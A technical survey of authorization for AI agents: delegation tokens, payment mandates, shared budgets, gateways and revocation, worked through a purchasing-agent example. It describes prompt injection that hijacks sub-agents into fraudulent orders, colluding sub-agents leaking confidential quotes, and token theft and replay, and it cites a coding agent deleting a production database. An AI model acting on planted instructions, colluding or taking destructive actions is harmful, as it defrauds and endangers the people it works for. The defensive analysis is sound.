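Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), from March 2026, adds names, purposes and results to Biscuit's chain. It also defines how to send tokens over ordinary web requests and over two protocols for agents, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for calling tools and Agent2Agent (A2A) for passing tasks between agents. Prakash cites a scan by the security company Knostic, which found that none of about 2,000 MCP servers used authentication. Narrowing a token's authority has no effect on such servers, because they don't check tokens.

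AIP has two token formats. The compact one is an ordinary signed token for a single handover, and its holder can't narrow it. The chained one is a Biscuit. An agent that starts with a compact token and later needs to delegate must get the issuer to create a chained one, so Ana's purchasing agent should start with a chained token.

A chained token can contain three kinds of block:

- The authority block names the principal's system and sets the permissions, budget, expiry and maximum number of delegations, which is three by default.
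- Each delegation block names the giver and the recipient, narrows the permissions and states the purpose of the handover.
- A completion block records the outcome, including a hash of the result, the cost and whether anyone verified the work.

Three delegations are just enough for Ana's chain, and the quote reader couldn't start a helper of its own.

The completion block is optional, and by default the agent that did the work fills it in. That agent's signature establishes who reported the result but not whether the report is true. In earlier work, Prakash found that choosing agents by their self-reported quality systematically selects the worst ones. AIP lets the delegating agent or an outside auditor add a signature after checking the work, but doesn't require it. With 200 sub-agents that each live for 30 seconds, the purchasing agent would have to check their work quickly or keep the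 evidence for later.

When an agent makes a call, the service checks that the declared budget isn't negative but doesn't track what the agent has already spent. The software that runs the agents has to track spending.

Prakash measured AIP on one Apple laptop, using implementations in Python and Rust. The compact results are averages over 1,000 runs, and the chained ones over 100 runs at each length:

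| Token | Size in bytes (Python / Rust) | Time to verify in milliseconds (Python / Rust) |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | 356 / 356 | 0.189 / 0.049 |
| Chained, no delegation | 444 / 520 | 0.110 / 0.188 |
| Chained, three delegations | 1,512 / 1,696 | 0.315 / 0.516 |
| Chained, five delegations | 2,196 / 2,448 | 0.447 / 0.745 |

The chained format is slower in Rust, even though Rust is usually the faster language. Prakash says this is because the Rust library evaluates the rules more thoroughly. Either way, Ana's chain would take about half a millisecond to verify and would fit easily in a web request.

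In a test with real web requests on the same machine, a tool call took 0.30 milliseconds without authentication, 0.52 with a compact token and 0.48 with a chained one. Prakash also had one agent delegate to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over ten runs, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds, or 0.086%. Verification speed is therefore not the obstacle, although none of these tests involved a real network or heavy load. A network would mostly add delays unrelated to AIP.

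The security results deserve more caution. Prakash made 100 attempts at each of six attacks and compared AIP with ordinary signed tokens and with no authentication:

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the granted permissions | rejected | rejected |
| Delegating more often than allowed | rejected | accepted |
| Presenting an expired token | rejected | rejected |
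| Checking a token against the wrong key | rejected | rejected |
| Delegating without stating a purpose | rejected | accepted |
| Altering a token | rejected | rejected |

AIP rejected all 600 attempts, and the system without authentication accepted them all. But these checks produce the same result every time, so repeating an attack 100 times provides little more evidence than trying it once. The two attacks that only AIP stopped break rules that AIP introduced, and an ordinary token could include a delegation limit if services agreed to check it. The purpose rule is also easy to satisfy, because the field can contain any text, such as "task".

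The tests show that the implementations enforce their own rules but don't cover the attacks that Prakash's threat model lists as unsolved, such as collusion between agents or the use of a stolen token before it expires. AIP also supports only Ed25519 and has no procedure for switching to another algorithm. That simplification was defensible in March, but it looks riskier now that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced weaknesses in cryptography without naming the affected algorithms.

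### Six types of delegation

Tokens carry restrictions to the service that needs them. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep the restrictions in a central graph of people, agents and resources, and check the graph at every request. They distinguish six types of delegation, shown here with examples from Ana's errand:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The agent has all of the giver's authority | The agent can do whatever Ana can |
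| Scoped | Only some actions or resources | Pump parts only |
| Conditional | Only while a condition holds | Only from the company's own network |
| Temporal | Only within a period | Until Friday |
| Depth-bounded | At most K further handovers | With K = 1, a sub-agent can't delegate again |
| Group | Several people must approve | Two of three managers |

The types can overlap. R(1) in Ana's chain, for example, is both scoped and temporal.

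In this model, an agent can open a document only if a person has permission to open it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the document. Ibrahim and Li prove that their system never grants an agent access unless all three conditions hold, provided that the company's existing access rules meet certain requirements. They also prove that adding agents does not change people's own permissions.

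The proof provides a useful guarantee that authority begins with a person who has it, but it doesn't guarantee attenuation, which means that each agent gets less authority than the one before. Someone has to define what makes one grant narrower than another, and Ibrahim and Li leave that to whoever designs the policy. A limit of 400 euros is obviously narrower than one of 5,000, but it's less clear whether "read all quotes" is narrower than "order one seal".

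They only sketch depth-bounded and group delegation. If the depth limit K is small, a designer could write a separate relation for each level of the chain. For group delegation, a trusted program could check the approvals before adding the delegation to the graph.

Ibrahim and Li tested the model's speed with OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system, on synthetic data resembling Google Drive and Slack. They compared the original access rules with the same rules plus agents, sessions and chains, using up to about 786,000 relations. Each test with agents consisted of 1,000 operations, 80% of them access checks and 20% new delegations. The median check stayed under 7 milliseconds. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as without agents, so some checks in large graphs must have been much slower than the median. Adding a delegation and a session took a median of 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds,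 so registering Ana's 200 sub-agents one after another would take one to two seconds. That's acceptable for agents that live for 30 seconds, though AIP's local signing is about ten times faster.

Ibrahim and Li assume a central trust domain that all the agents can reach, but the distributor is outside it. A graph seems better inside Ana's company, where administrators want to see and change who may do what, while a token suits the order that leaves the company. The two can be combined because their design can accept facts from verified tokens.

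### Four attacks on Ana's chain

Macaroons and Biscuits are both bearer tokens by default, so anyone who copies one can use it. Attenuation only limits what they can do with it. A thief who copies the quote reader's token from a log file can read quote 4471 until the 20 seconds run out, while a thief with the purchasing agent's token could order pump parts until Friday. A dishonest supplier could also reuse a token at another supplier, which is why R(2) names the distributor.

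Proof of possession would stop both kinds of theft. Birgisson and colleagues suggest a restriction that requires the holder to present a message signed with a particular private key. But every restriction stays in force along a chain. If the purchasing agent's macaroon requires the purchasing agent's signature, so does every macaroon derived from it, and sub-agent 137 can't supply that signature. A parent should add such a restriction only for a recipient that won't delegate further, like the quote reader. A better design for long chains would have each handover name the next agent's key and require a signature from the last key only. AIP's delegation blocks already name the recipient, but Prakash still relies on encrypted connections and one-time values to stop a thief from replaying a token before it expires.

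An attacker could also try to splice two chains, as can happen with token exchange. In a macaroon, each signature depends on everything before it, so the quote reader can't move R(3) to a macaroon with a less restrictive beginning unless it also has that macaroon's signature. To protect the separate proofs from other services, Birgisson and colleagues also have the client tie each one to the macaroon it accompanies, for instance by hashing the two signatures together. Biscuit allows outside parties to sign blocks, and *Auth Biscuit Crypto*, the Haskell library's documentation, describes a check that such a block belongs directly after the block before it.

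These defences don't help if an agent holds two complete tokens and uses the wrong one. For example, the distributor's sales agent might be working for Ana and another customer at the same time, and present the other customer's token when it reserves Ana's seals. Both chains are genuine, so every signature is correct. An investigator might later find the mistake by reading AIP's statement of purpose, but a service that only checks that the field isn't empty won't detect it.

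Collusion between sub-agents is harder to stop. Suppose one sub-agent may read the distributor's confidential quote and another may write to a rival supplier. The first can pass the price to the second, which sends it to the rival, and each stays within its own permissions. The attenuation formula still sets an upper limit, because both sub-agents received subsets of the purchasing agent's authority and neither can make a request that the purchasing agent couldn't have made itself. But the purchasing agent may have separated the two permissions precisely to prevent this leak. Prakash says that AIP doesn't prevent collusion within granted permissions, and that the record of who delegated to whom only partly helps to detect it.

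A parent can also collude with its helper. If sub-agent 137 gives the quote reader a copy of its own token instead of a narrowed one, the reader can place orders for up to 400 euros. The copy's signatures are still valid because nobody has removed a restriction. Only proof of possession would expose the copy, and that check fails if sub-agent 137 also shares its private key or signs requests for the reader.

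For the last attack, suppose the purchasing agent adds a restriction that the distributor's software doesn't recognize, such as "only seals certified for drinking water". If the software ignores it, sub-agent 137 can order any seals without anyone altering the token. The software must therefore reject any token containing a restriction it doesn't recognize. Macaroons are designed to work this way. The service first lists the restrictions it has confirmed for the current request, and verification fails if the token contains any others. Biscuit's older documentation, *Biscuit authentication and authorization token*, likewise states that one failed restriction invalidates the whole token. AIP requires services to reject rules more complex than they support.

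A restriction can also disappear before it reaches the service. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The company records this correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending mail without limiting the message or recipient. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver anything to anyone. The survey's condition for avoiding this is that the credential must allow only effects that the original policy also allows. Testing this requires an accurate description of everything the service can do, updated whenever the service changes.

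Rejecting unknown restrictions is safe, but it can block legitimate purchases. If only three of Ana's 200 suppliers understand the drinking-water rule, the other 197 will refuse her agents, and her company will be tempted to drop the rule. Birgisson and colleagues expected services to share a library of common restrictions, such as expiry times and network addresses, and to define the rest themselves. For purchasing, that library would also need product types, prices with their currency, and delivery terms, and suppliers would have to agree on what each one means.

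## Limits set in advance when no person approves each action

Somebody has to decide what a token should allow, however narrow it is. Ana could decide each time an agent wants to do something, or once before the agents start. For online payments, banks often ask the customer each time by sending a prompt to their phone and waiting for an answer, which suits someone who makes three payments a week.

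### Too many requests for one person

South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to "Reallocate budget to maximize click-through rate". Within seconds, the agent makes hundreds of calls to pause campaigns, change bids and move funds. If each call needed approval, either the work would stop or the analyst would start approving calls without reading them, which South calls consent fatigue. Someone who approves by reflex will also approve a harmful request, so, as South points out, more prompts can make a system less secure.

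South predicts that people will approve agents' requests reflexively, but supports this with examples rather than measurements of how people answer such requests. The prediction seems plausible given how people dismiss cookie banners, but it doesn't establish how many requests a person can handle before their decisions get worse.

Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets an agent request a person's approval even when that person is somewhere else. The agent sends its request to the authorization server, which notifies Ana on her phone. The request can include a short message telling her what she is approving. The agent can do other work while it waits. It can check with the server at intervals, wait for a notice that the answer is ready, or have the server deliver the result directly.

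If Ana is in a meeting for an hour, her answer arrives 120 sub-agent lifetimes after the question, so the request has to belong to something that lasts longer, such as the purchasing agent. CIBA also doesn't reduce the number of requests, and 200 notifications on a phone are no easier to read than 200 pages in a browser. South suggests using CIBA for exceptions, so that fixed rules permit routine actions and only an unusual one triggers a message to Ana.

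### What a mandate contains

A *mandate* is a signed statement, made in advance, of what an agent may do and within what limits. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe such a grant as a band in *Provable Authority*, a design paper from the identity company ChainIT. The agent acts without human involvement inside the band, but a person must approve any transaction that pays a new supplier, changes a destination account or exceeds a set amount. They argue that requiring confirmation of every transaction would make the delegation meaningless.

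Ana's mandate needs at least a purpose, a spending limit, a list of permitted sellers and an expiry date. With only a spending limit, the agent could buy 5,000 euros' worth of gift cards, and with only a purpose, it could buy a ten-year supply of seals. The list of sellers matters most against theft, because the agent can't directly pay a thief who isn't on it.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let agents buy things with mandates like this. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases with no person present. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, is now continuing the work. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy. A payment mandate shows the credential provider what the agent may pay. The credential provider is the company, such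 as a wallet provider, that supplies the payment credential.

Ana's decisions would translate into AP2 roughly as follows:

| Ana's decision | AP2 constraint | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts, and how many | Line items | Seller |
| Which sellers | Allowed merchants and allowed payees | Seller and credential provider |
| Maximum for one order | Amount range | Credential provider |
| 5,000 euros in total | Budget, combined with permission to reuse the mandate | Credential provider |
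| Until Friday | Expiry time | Seller and credential provider |

Keeping the spending limits in the payment mandate has a commercial advantage, because a seller that uses another company to process payments needn't learn that Ana would pay up to 5,000 euros.

The parts themselves are harder to translate into constraints. AP2's standard constraint lists acceptable products by identifier and requires the order to match the listed quantities exactly. Ana's "pump parts" would have to become a list of product numbers, and "a few spares if they're cheap" has no standard form. The constraint also doesn't support splitting one checkout mandate across several orders. Implementers can define their own constraints, but every seller that receives one must know how to evaluate it.

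### A purchase with nobody present

For a single order of pump seals, AP2's procedure would work like this:

1. The purchasing agent repeats back to Ana what it thinks she wants and drafts an *open* checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. These contain her limits and the agent's public key.
2. A trusted screen shows her the contents. She confirms with, say, a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates. Ana can now leave.
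3. The agent fills a cart, and the distributor signs a description of the order and its price.
4. The agent writes a *closed* mandate of each kind for this one order and signs both with its own private key. Both contain a hash of the distributor's signed description.
5. The credential provider checks the closed payment mandate against the open one and issues a payment token.
6. The distributor makes the same comparison for the checkout mandates. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
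7. The distributor and the processor return signed receipts.

The shared hash prevents anyone from attaching the payment mandate for 40 seals to an order for a pump. A thief who copies the open mandates can't use them without the agent's private key. If the distributor is unsure what Ana wants, it can reject the mandate with an error that brings her back to approve the exact order.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids the trusted screen from using a language model and requires deterministic code to do all the checking. It leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope, so sub-agent 137 has no standard way to receive part of Ana's mandate. It could find the seals and ask the purchasing agent to sign for them, which keeps spending in one place but makes 200 sub-agents wait for one signer. Giving each sub-agent a copy of the purchasing agent's private key would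 be faster but much less secure.

### Presenting the same mandate twice

A signature remains valid if somebody presents it again. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) examined this weakness in AP2 before version 0.2. They found that the specification didn't require services to record which mandates an agent had already used, or to check at the moment of payment that a mandate was meant for the seller being paid.

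If a connection fails after the distributor has accepted an order, the agent may wrongly assume the order failed and send the mandate again. An attacker could also copy a mandate from a debugging log, or redirect it to another seller that uses the same payment processor.

Lan and colleagues built a verifier with two extra checks. One computes a hash of the task, the agent, the seller and the permitted action, and compares it with a hash inside the signed mandate. The other records a one-time value from each mandate and rejects any mandate whose value is already on record. They simulated attacks against each combination:

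| Checks | Reuse with the same seller and task | Use with another seller or task |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | accepted | accepted |
| Plus the context hash | accepted | rejected |
| Plus the one-time value | rejected | accepted |
| Plus both | rejected | rejected |

The full verifier stopped every simulated attack, and the basic one stopped none. As with Prakash's tests, the 100% rate mainly confirms that the code follows its design. More usefully, the results show that neither check can replace the other. The verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second, but its reported component times barely change between 100 and 10,000 requests a second, so they provide little evidence of how it would perform in a busy payment service.

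Version 0.2 of AP2 added defences against replay. In its published examples, a closed mandate contains its intended recipient, a one-time value and a hash of the open mandate it came from. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) still list replay among 48 threats to the new version. They rate its risk at 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent. The rating rises to 6.7 for a group because several agents can present the same authorization at once. They found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own.

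Another gap is that an agent can derive ten closed mandates from one open mandate, each with a fresh one-time value, and send them to ten suppliers. A check for repeated values accepts them all because none is a copy. Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to present an open mandate again until it has received a rejection for the last attempt. But AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, and a hijacked agent has no reason to follow this rule. Ana therefore needs someone other than the agent to count how many times the open mandate is used.

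### Why narrower tokens cannot protect a shared budget

If each of the 200 sub-agents holds the full 5,000-euro limit, together they can spend a million euros without any of them breaking a rule. Attenuation reduces this figure, but with the 400-euro limit that sub-agent 137 received, they could still spend 80,000 euros by placing one order each. They could spend more by placing several, because the limit applies to each order separately.

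To guarantee the total with fixed limits alone, the purchasing agent would have to satisfy this condition before any sub-agent started:

```
k(1)·c(1) + k(2)·c(2) + … + k(200)·c(200) ≤ 5,000
```

Here c(i) is the most that sub-agent i may spend on one order, and k(i) is the number of orders it may place. If the sub-agents have equal shares and may place one order each, the limit for each is 25 euros. This keeps total spending within the budget, but no sub-agent can buy a 300-euro box of seals, and the 199 that find nothing still hold 4,975 euros between them.

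A better division would depend on which sub-agent finds the seals, and nobody knows that when the tokens are issued. The distributor can't correct the problem either, because it can read the limit in sub-agent 137's token but has no record of what the other 199 have spent elsewhere, and that amount may have changed since the token was issued.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) tests this on groups of agents making purchases. Although every purchase stayed within its own cap and every agent within a rate limit, the combined exposure exceeded the tolerated amount in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. When the system also checked a shared budget before each purchase, the total never went over.

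### Reserving money before each order

A common account solves the problem if each sub-agent reserves money in it before ordering. The account keeps three numbers and applies one rule:

```
available = budget − spent − reserved
if price ≤ available:  reserved = reserved + price
otherwise:             refuse
```

The software must check the balance and update it in one indivisible, or *atomic*, step. Blackburn and colleagues give the example of an agent that has $5,000 of its monthly allowance left when two $4,000 requests arrive at the same moment. If the software reads the balance for both requests before updating it, both appear affordable and the agent spends $8,000. With an atomic reservation, one request succeeds and the other fails.

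In their design, an order by sub-agent 137 would go through these steps:

1. The sub-agent proposes an exact order. The control software computes a hash over the seller, amount, destination account and other details.
2. The software checks the order against the mandate and reserves the price.
3. It issues a credential that is good for this hash, once, for seconds or minutes.
4. The payment service recomputes the hash from the instruction it is about to carry out. If the two match, it uses up the credential and pays.
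5. The account moves the money from "reserved" to "spent", or releases it if the payment failed.

With this procedure, two sub-agents couldn't both order parts for 3,000 euros and leave an auditor to discover it afterwards.

The protection works only if the payment service refuses any instruction without such a credential. If the distributor ships on thirty days' credit, nothing is paid when the agent orders, so the distributor itself would have to demand proof of a reservation. Blackburn and colleagues describe how this should work but report no tests, and their company sells the platform it would run on.

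AP2's budget constraint requires something similar, since the credential provider must add each approved amount to a running total. That works if all of Ana's payments go through one provider. If her company lets the agent choose between cards from two providers, each could approve 5,000 euros unless they shared a running total.

### Delay, stranded money and central control

Each reservation requires a round trip to the account. The delay hardly matters for Ana, because the sub-agents spend most of their time waiting for language models and suppliers, and only a few of them order anything. It would matter more for agents that make thousands of tiny payments for data.

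The timing of reservations makes a bigger difference. If every sub-agent reserved 400 euros when it started, the first twelve would take 4,800 euros and the other 188 would get nothing. Sub-agents should reserve money only when they have found something to buy, and only its actual price. An agent that doesn't know the final cost has to reserve a cautiously high estimate, which leaves money unused. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, actual exposure settled at 48% of the tolerated amount for this reason.

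Sub-agents also expire while holding reservations. Suppose sub-agent 137 reserves 300 euros and sends the order, but its 30 seconds run out before the distributor replies. If the account releases the money and the order went through, Ana's company may overspend. If the account keeps the money reserved, another sub-agent may be unable to buy parts she needs. Blackburn and colleagues treat the outcome as unknown and require the payment software to check what happened before another attempt. Software that outlives the sub-agent must do this check.

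An attacker can exploit the same caution. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) assumes that a malicious agent may request overlapping budgets, trigger retry storms or withhold the message that a job is finished. Its design sacrifices availability to protect the total budget, and some of that budget may be stranded as a result. Even if a hijacked sub-agent can't steal Ana's 5,000 euros, it might be able to lock them up until Friday.

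Finally, whoever runs a common account can block any order and read them all, and if the account fails, purchases stop. That is acceptable inside Ana's company, which already controls its own bank account. Agents from several companies with a joint budget would first have to agree on who runs the account. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* partly addresses these problems by splitting a budget into branches that keep their own records. Five branches of 1,000 euros each could work independently, but none could place an order for 1,200 euros without first combining funds with another.

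### Session budgets and histories

Money isn't the only thing that adds up. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, applies the same idea to everything an agent does during one session. A gateway outside the model receives each proposed action and compares it with what the session has already done. It enforces six ceilings, which cover:

- how many times agents may delegate
- the total potential damage, which Muruaga calls the blast radius
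- the number of irreversible actions
- the sensitivity of the data
- combinations of actions across different systems
- computing cost

A sub-agent inherits what its parent has already used up. Muruaga proves that the potential damage therefore can't grow from parent to child. The proof covers only a single chain of delegation, though, and Ana's 200 sub-agents work in parallel. To limit them as a group, the gateway would need to keep one shared count and update it before each action.

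The gateway also keeps a history of the kinds of action taken. An administrator can prohibit one kind of action from following another, such as sending a message outside the company after reading a confidential document, even if each is allowed alone. This could stop the two colluding sub-agents that pass a distributor's confidential quote to a rival, provided both belong to the same session and the gateway handles their requests one at a time. Prohibiting longer sequences catches an agent that first copies the document somewhere harmless and sends the copy later. Muruaga acknowledges that an attacker can evade these rules by spreading the actions over two sessions.

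These rules are only as good as the list of prohibited pairs. In one test, removing a single pair raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. The list can also prohibit something the job requires. Ana's agents must read confidential quotes and write to suppliers, so they couldn't complete the errand if that pair were banned. Muruaga lets a declared purpose override a ban if the purpose explicitly authorises both actions, but the override allows a leak as well as an honest negotiation. A more precise rule would have to identify which supplier's quote the agent read and who it is writing to.

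### A hijacked agent with a valid mandate

A *confused deputy* is a program that an unauthorized person has misled into using its authority on their behalf. Prompt injection can turn an agent into a confused deputy that carries out an attacker's instructions with its own valid credentials.

Suppose Ana's mandate permits purchases from an online marketplace, and a seller there hides a message in its listing saying that only these seals fit the pump and that they cost 390 euros. The usual seals cost 60 euros. Sub-agent 137 acts on the message and places the order. The seals are pump parts, the price is under 400 euros, the marketplace is on Ana's list and it isn't Friday yet. The account has enough money, so the reservation succeeds, and every signature is correct.

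If the message fools other sub-agents too, the shared account allows twelve such orders, for 4,680 euros, and refuses the thirteenth. Without the shared account, 200 orders would cost 78,000 euros. The mandate limits the loss until somebody stops the agents, but it doesn't prevent the fraud.

The list of sellers protected Ana less than it seemed to, because the marketplace stood between her and the actual seller. Aviv and colleagues identify this as a weakness in AP2, where a user may approve a marketplace while a hidden merchant supplies the goods and sets the price. AP2's signatures also protect a transaction only after the agent has put it together. Listings, search results and messages from other agents influence the order before anyone signs it. Lan and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their verifier can't stop a manipulated agent from using a valid mandate.

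Content an agent reads may inform its decisions but must not give it authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a trusted directory, which an agent may use to find the right recipient for a report but not as approval to send that recipient more information. Similarly, Ana's agent may use a listing to find out which seal fits, but the listing must not be able to add a seller to her mandate or raise her limit. This restriction holds only if software outside the model keeps the mandate and the limit.

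### How often attacks succeed

Muruaga cites two tests of how often models follow planted instructions. In Gray Swan's IPI Arena, 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models succeeded 0.5% to 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. In the TRAP benchmark, the range was 13% to 43% for six leading models. The gap suggests the rate depends heavily on which tasks and attacks the testers choose. Muruaga's paper dates from August, so neither test covers models released since then.

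Even the lowest rate is a problem for a large group. If all 200 sub-agents read a page with an attack that works 0.5% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Copies of one model may well fail together, which would make the outcome less predictable without making it safer.

Muruaga therefore assumes that the attack on the model has already succeeded and tests what the gateway then stops. The main test uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In each of 609 combinations of task and attack, the test software inserts the exact call the attacker wants after the agent's first legitimate action. Another benchmark, InjecAgent, supplies 1,054 prepared cases.

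| Attack | Succeeded without the gateway | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out (AgentDojo) | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Manipulating records or bookings (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Deleting things (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Stealing data (InjecAgent) | 100% | 0% |
| Doing direct harm (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |

Some attacks failed even without the gateway because the inserted call didn't achieve its goal. The last row is the most relevant to Ana because each attack that got through there was a single action the agent was allowed to take, as an order for overpriced seals would be. Muruaga says that stopping such attacks requires checking the details of each call, which the gateway doesn't do.

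The results also cover only the benchmark's attacks, not the worst possible ones. An attacker who knew the rules would choose a harmful action that the rules permit.

### Stating the task's purpose

The reductions for manipulation and deletion come mainly from comparing each action with the session's declared purpose. Whoever starts the session declares the purpose before the agent runs, and the agent can't change it. The declaration includes a sentence about the goal, but the software enforces the more exact parts, which list the permitted actions and resources and the things the agent must never touch. This makes the declaration much stronger than the purpose field in Prakash's protocol, which accepts any text.

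The purpose set for Ana's quote collectors could permit reading price lists and requesting quotes but not ordering. A hijacked quote collector then couldn't buy anything, even if its token would have allowed it. The purchasing agent must be able to order, so its purpose can't rule out an attack that places an order. The same overlap between what the task permits and what the attack does accounts for 14 of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that got past Muruaga's gateway. Twelve of them created calendar events during tasks that legitimately involved similar changes.

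Tighter rules also prevent agents from completing some legitimate tasks. Over 949 combinations of task and attack, the share of user tasks that the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval. It fell by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. In the banking tasks, completion dropped from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them. Real approvals would probably recover less, because real people get tired and are sometimes unavailable.

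### Approval for one risky operation

A service can let an agent work alone and still demand a person's approval for a particular operation. Muruaga's gateway decides when to ask by computing a score:

```
impact = w1 × irreversibility + w2 × potential damage + w3 × data sensitivity
```

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and an administrator sets the weights and a threshold. Above the threshold, the action needs a single-use approval valid only for that action, with those details, in that session.

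The distributor could apply a simpler rule and require approval for any order that changes the delivery address. It would reject sub-agent 137's request and state that approval is missing. The purchasing agent would then use CIBA to send Ana the exact order, and her approval would include a hash of it. If sub-agent 137 has exited, a replacement can place the order, as long as the approval is tied to the order and the session rather than to one instance's key. If anyone changes the address again, the hash no longer matches and the distributor refuses the order. The hijacked agent can ask for approval but can't forge it, because it doesn't have Ana's key.

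If two of the 200 sub-agents trigger such a request, Ana spends 20 seconds on approvals instead of 33 minutes, and she has time to look up the address. Blackburn and colleagues add that approving one unusual order shouldn't widen the mandate, so the next unusual order needs its own approval.

If orders above 400 euros need approval, a hijacked agent can split a 2,000-euro order into five of 400 to avoid it. The threshold therefore also needs a running total for each seller or delivery address, and somebody has to keep that total in one place.

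Approval also depends on what Ana knows when she gives it. Blackburn and colleagues note that their design leaves open the risk that a properly authorised person has been deceived about an invoice. If the purchasing agent has wrongly told Ana that only the 390-euro seals fit her pump, she will see an accurate description of that order on the screen and probably approve it.

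## Expiry and revocation at machine speed

Suppose somebody at Ana's company notices, after the third order, that a marketplace listing has tricked her sub-agents into buying 390-euro seals. To stop further orders, the company can wait for the sub-agents' tokens to expire, revoke them, or terminate the processes that hold them.

A token can expire without anyone sending a message, because each service compares the token's end time with its own clock. Revocation can end a token's use sooner, but only at services that are notified of it or check for it. Terminating an agent's process stops that running copy of the agent, but doesn't prevent a thief who has already copied its token from using it.

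Doing all three can still fail. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token and sees the process exit. But the agent had already made a reservation and put a message in another system's queue. A remote worker can still pick up that message and complete the transaction. In their small test suite, an already scheduled action went through both times when the task was cancelled, and both times when authority was withdrawn only at its source. It failed when the system that would carry it out had also been told to refuse it. If sub-agent 137 has left an order in the marketplace's overnight queue, the marketplace therefore has to check again that the order is authorized before shipping it.

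### A bound on the harm

A simple formula limits how much a thief or a hijacked agent can do with one token:

```
harm ≤ v × min(L, D + P)
```

Here v is the number of actions per second, L is the token's remaining life when the misuse begins, D is the time until somebody detects the misuse, and P is the time the cancellation takes to reach every service and take effect. At 50 actions a second, the results are:

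| Situation | Misuse lasts | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, nobody notices | 3,600 seconds | 180,000 |
| 30-second token, nobody notices | 30 seconds | 1,500 |
| Either token, detected after 10 seconds and cancelled everywhere 2 seconds later | 12 seconds | 600 |

Most agents that wait for a language model can't take fifty actions a second, but an ordinary script with a stolen token easily can. The bound applies to each token separately, so if an attacker controls all 200 sub-agents, the figure in the second row rises to 300,000 actions.

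D is usually the hardest term to estimate. *Optional Traps* (2026) reports a few measurements from a test in which attacking agents could find a decoy credential that no honest agent needed. The system revoked three attacking agents as soon as they used the decoy, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving it to them, and denied their 58 later requests. Detection that fast would cut the one-hour case from 180,000 actions to between 1,950 and 2,950. It would not help with a 30-second token, which would already have expired. The decoy also caught a legitimate agent, which had the correct key but used the "leaked" one instead. Stopping a quote collector by mistake would do little harm, since the purchasing agent can start another, but stopping the purchasing agent would end the errand.

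In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) counts unauthorised actions only from the moment the issuer revokes the credential, so the totals exclude any taken before the problem is detected. In a simulation with an agent that performs 100 actions per time step, a token with 60 steps left allowed 6,000 unauthorised actions. Checking with the issuer every 23 steps reduced that to 2,400, and pushing the revocation over a network with a five-step delay reduced it to 500. A credential limited to 50 actions allowed 50. These results match Parakhin's formulas exactly because the simulated agent works at constant speed, so they confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about real networks.

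The last method, which South also recommends, is attractive because it caps an agent's actions however fast the agent works. But the agent must renew its credential more often, in this case after every 50 actions. A hijacked agent can't be trusted to count its own actions, so the services or the issuer must do it. If 200 suppliers count separately, a 50-action credential allows 10,000 actions. Parakhin recommends action limits for agents that exceed about ten actions a second. They would also suit Ana's slower quote collectors. Each collector makes only 20 calls to one supplier, so a 20-call limit would stop a thief with a copied token from making more.

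### Whether short lifetimes make revocation unnecessary

*FirecREST v2* (2025) describes an interface to supercomputers that lets services verify tokens without contacting the issuer. The paper accepts that these tokens can't be revoked and argues that very short lifetimes make immediate revocation "less critical". The second row of the table supports this, but revocation is still necessary in three situations that are common for agents.

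One is renewal. An agent with a long job often holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. If a hijacked purchasing agent can renew a 30-second token from Monday until Friday, L is four days, enough for about 17 million actions at 50 a second. *NEBULA* (2026), a specification for refresh tokens, calls immediate revocation their defining requirement and concludes that tokens that services can verify on their own are unsuitable for the purpose. Workload identity doesn't solve this, because a hijacked agent still passes attestation, so the platform keeps renewing its certificate.

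A hijacked parent agent can also start new sub-agents. If it narrows its own token locally, it can give each one a valid 30-second token without contacting the issuer. Limiting the length of the delegation chain doesn't prevent this, because the parent can create any number of sub-agents at the same level.

A single action may be enough to cause harm. An agent taking 50 actions a second finishes the first in a fiftieth of a second, before any detection system will react. Parakhin cites an AI coding agent on Replit that deleted a production database as an example of what long-lived tokens permit. This seems a poor example, because deleting a database can take a single command, which a one-second token would also allow. Parakhin is more convincing on confidential data, because an agent that has read 50 records still has their contents after it loses access.

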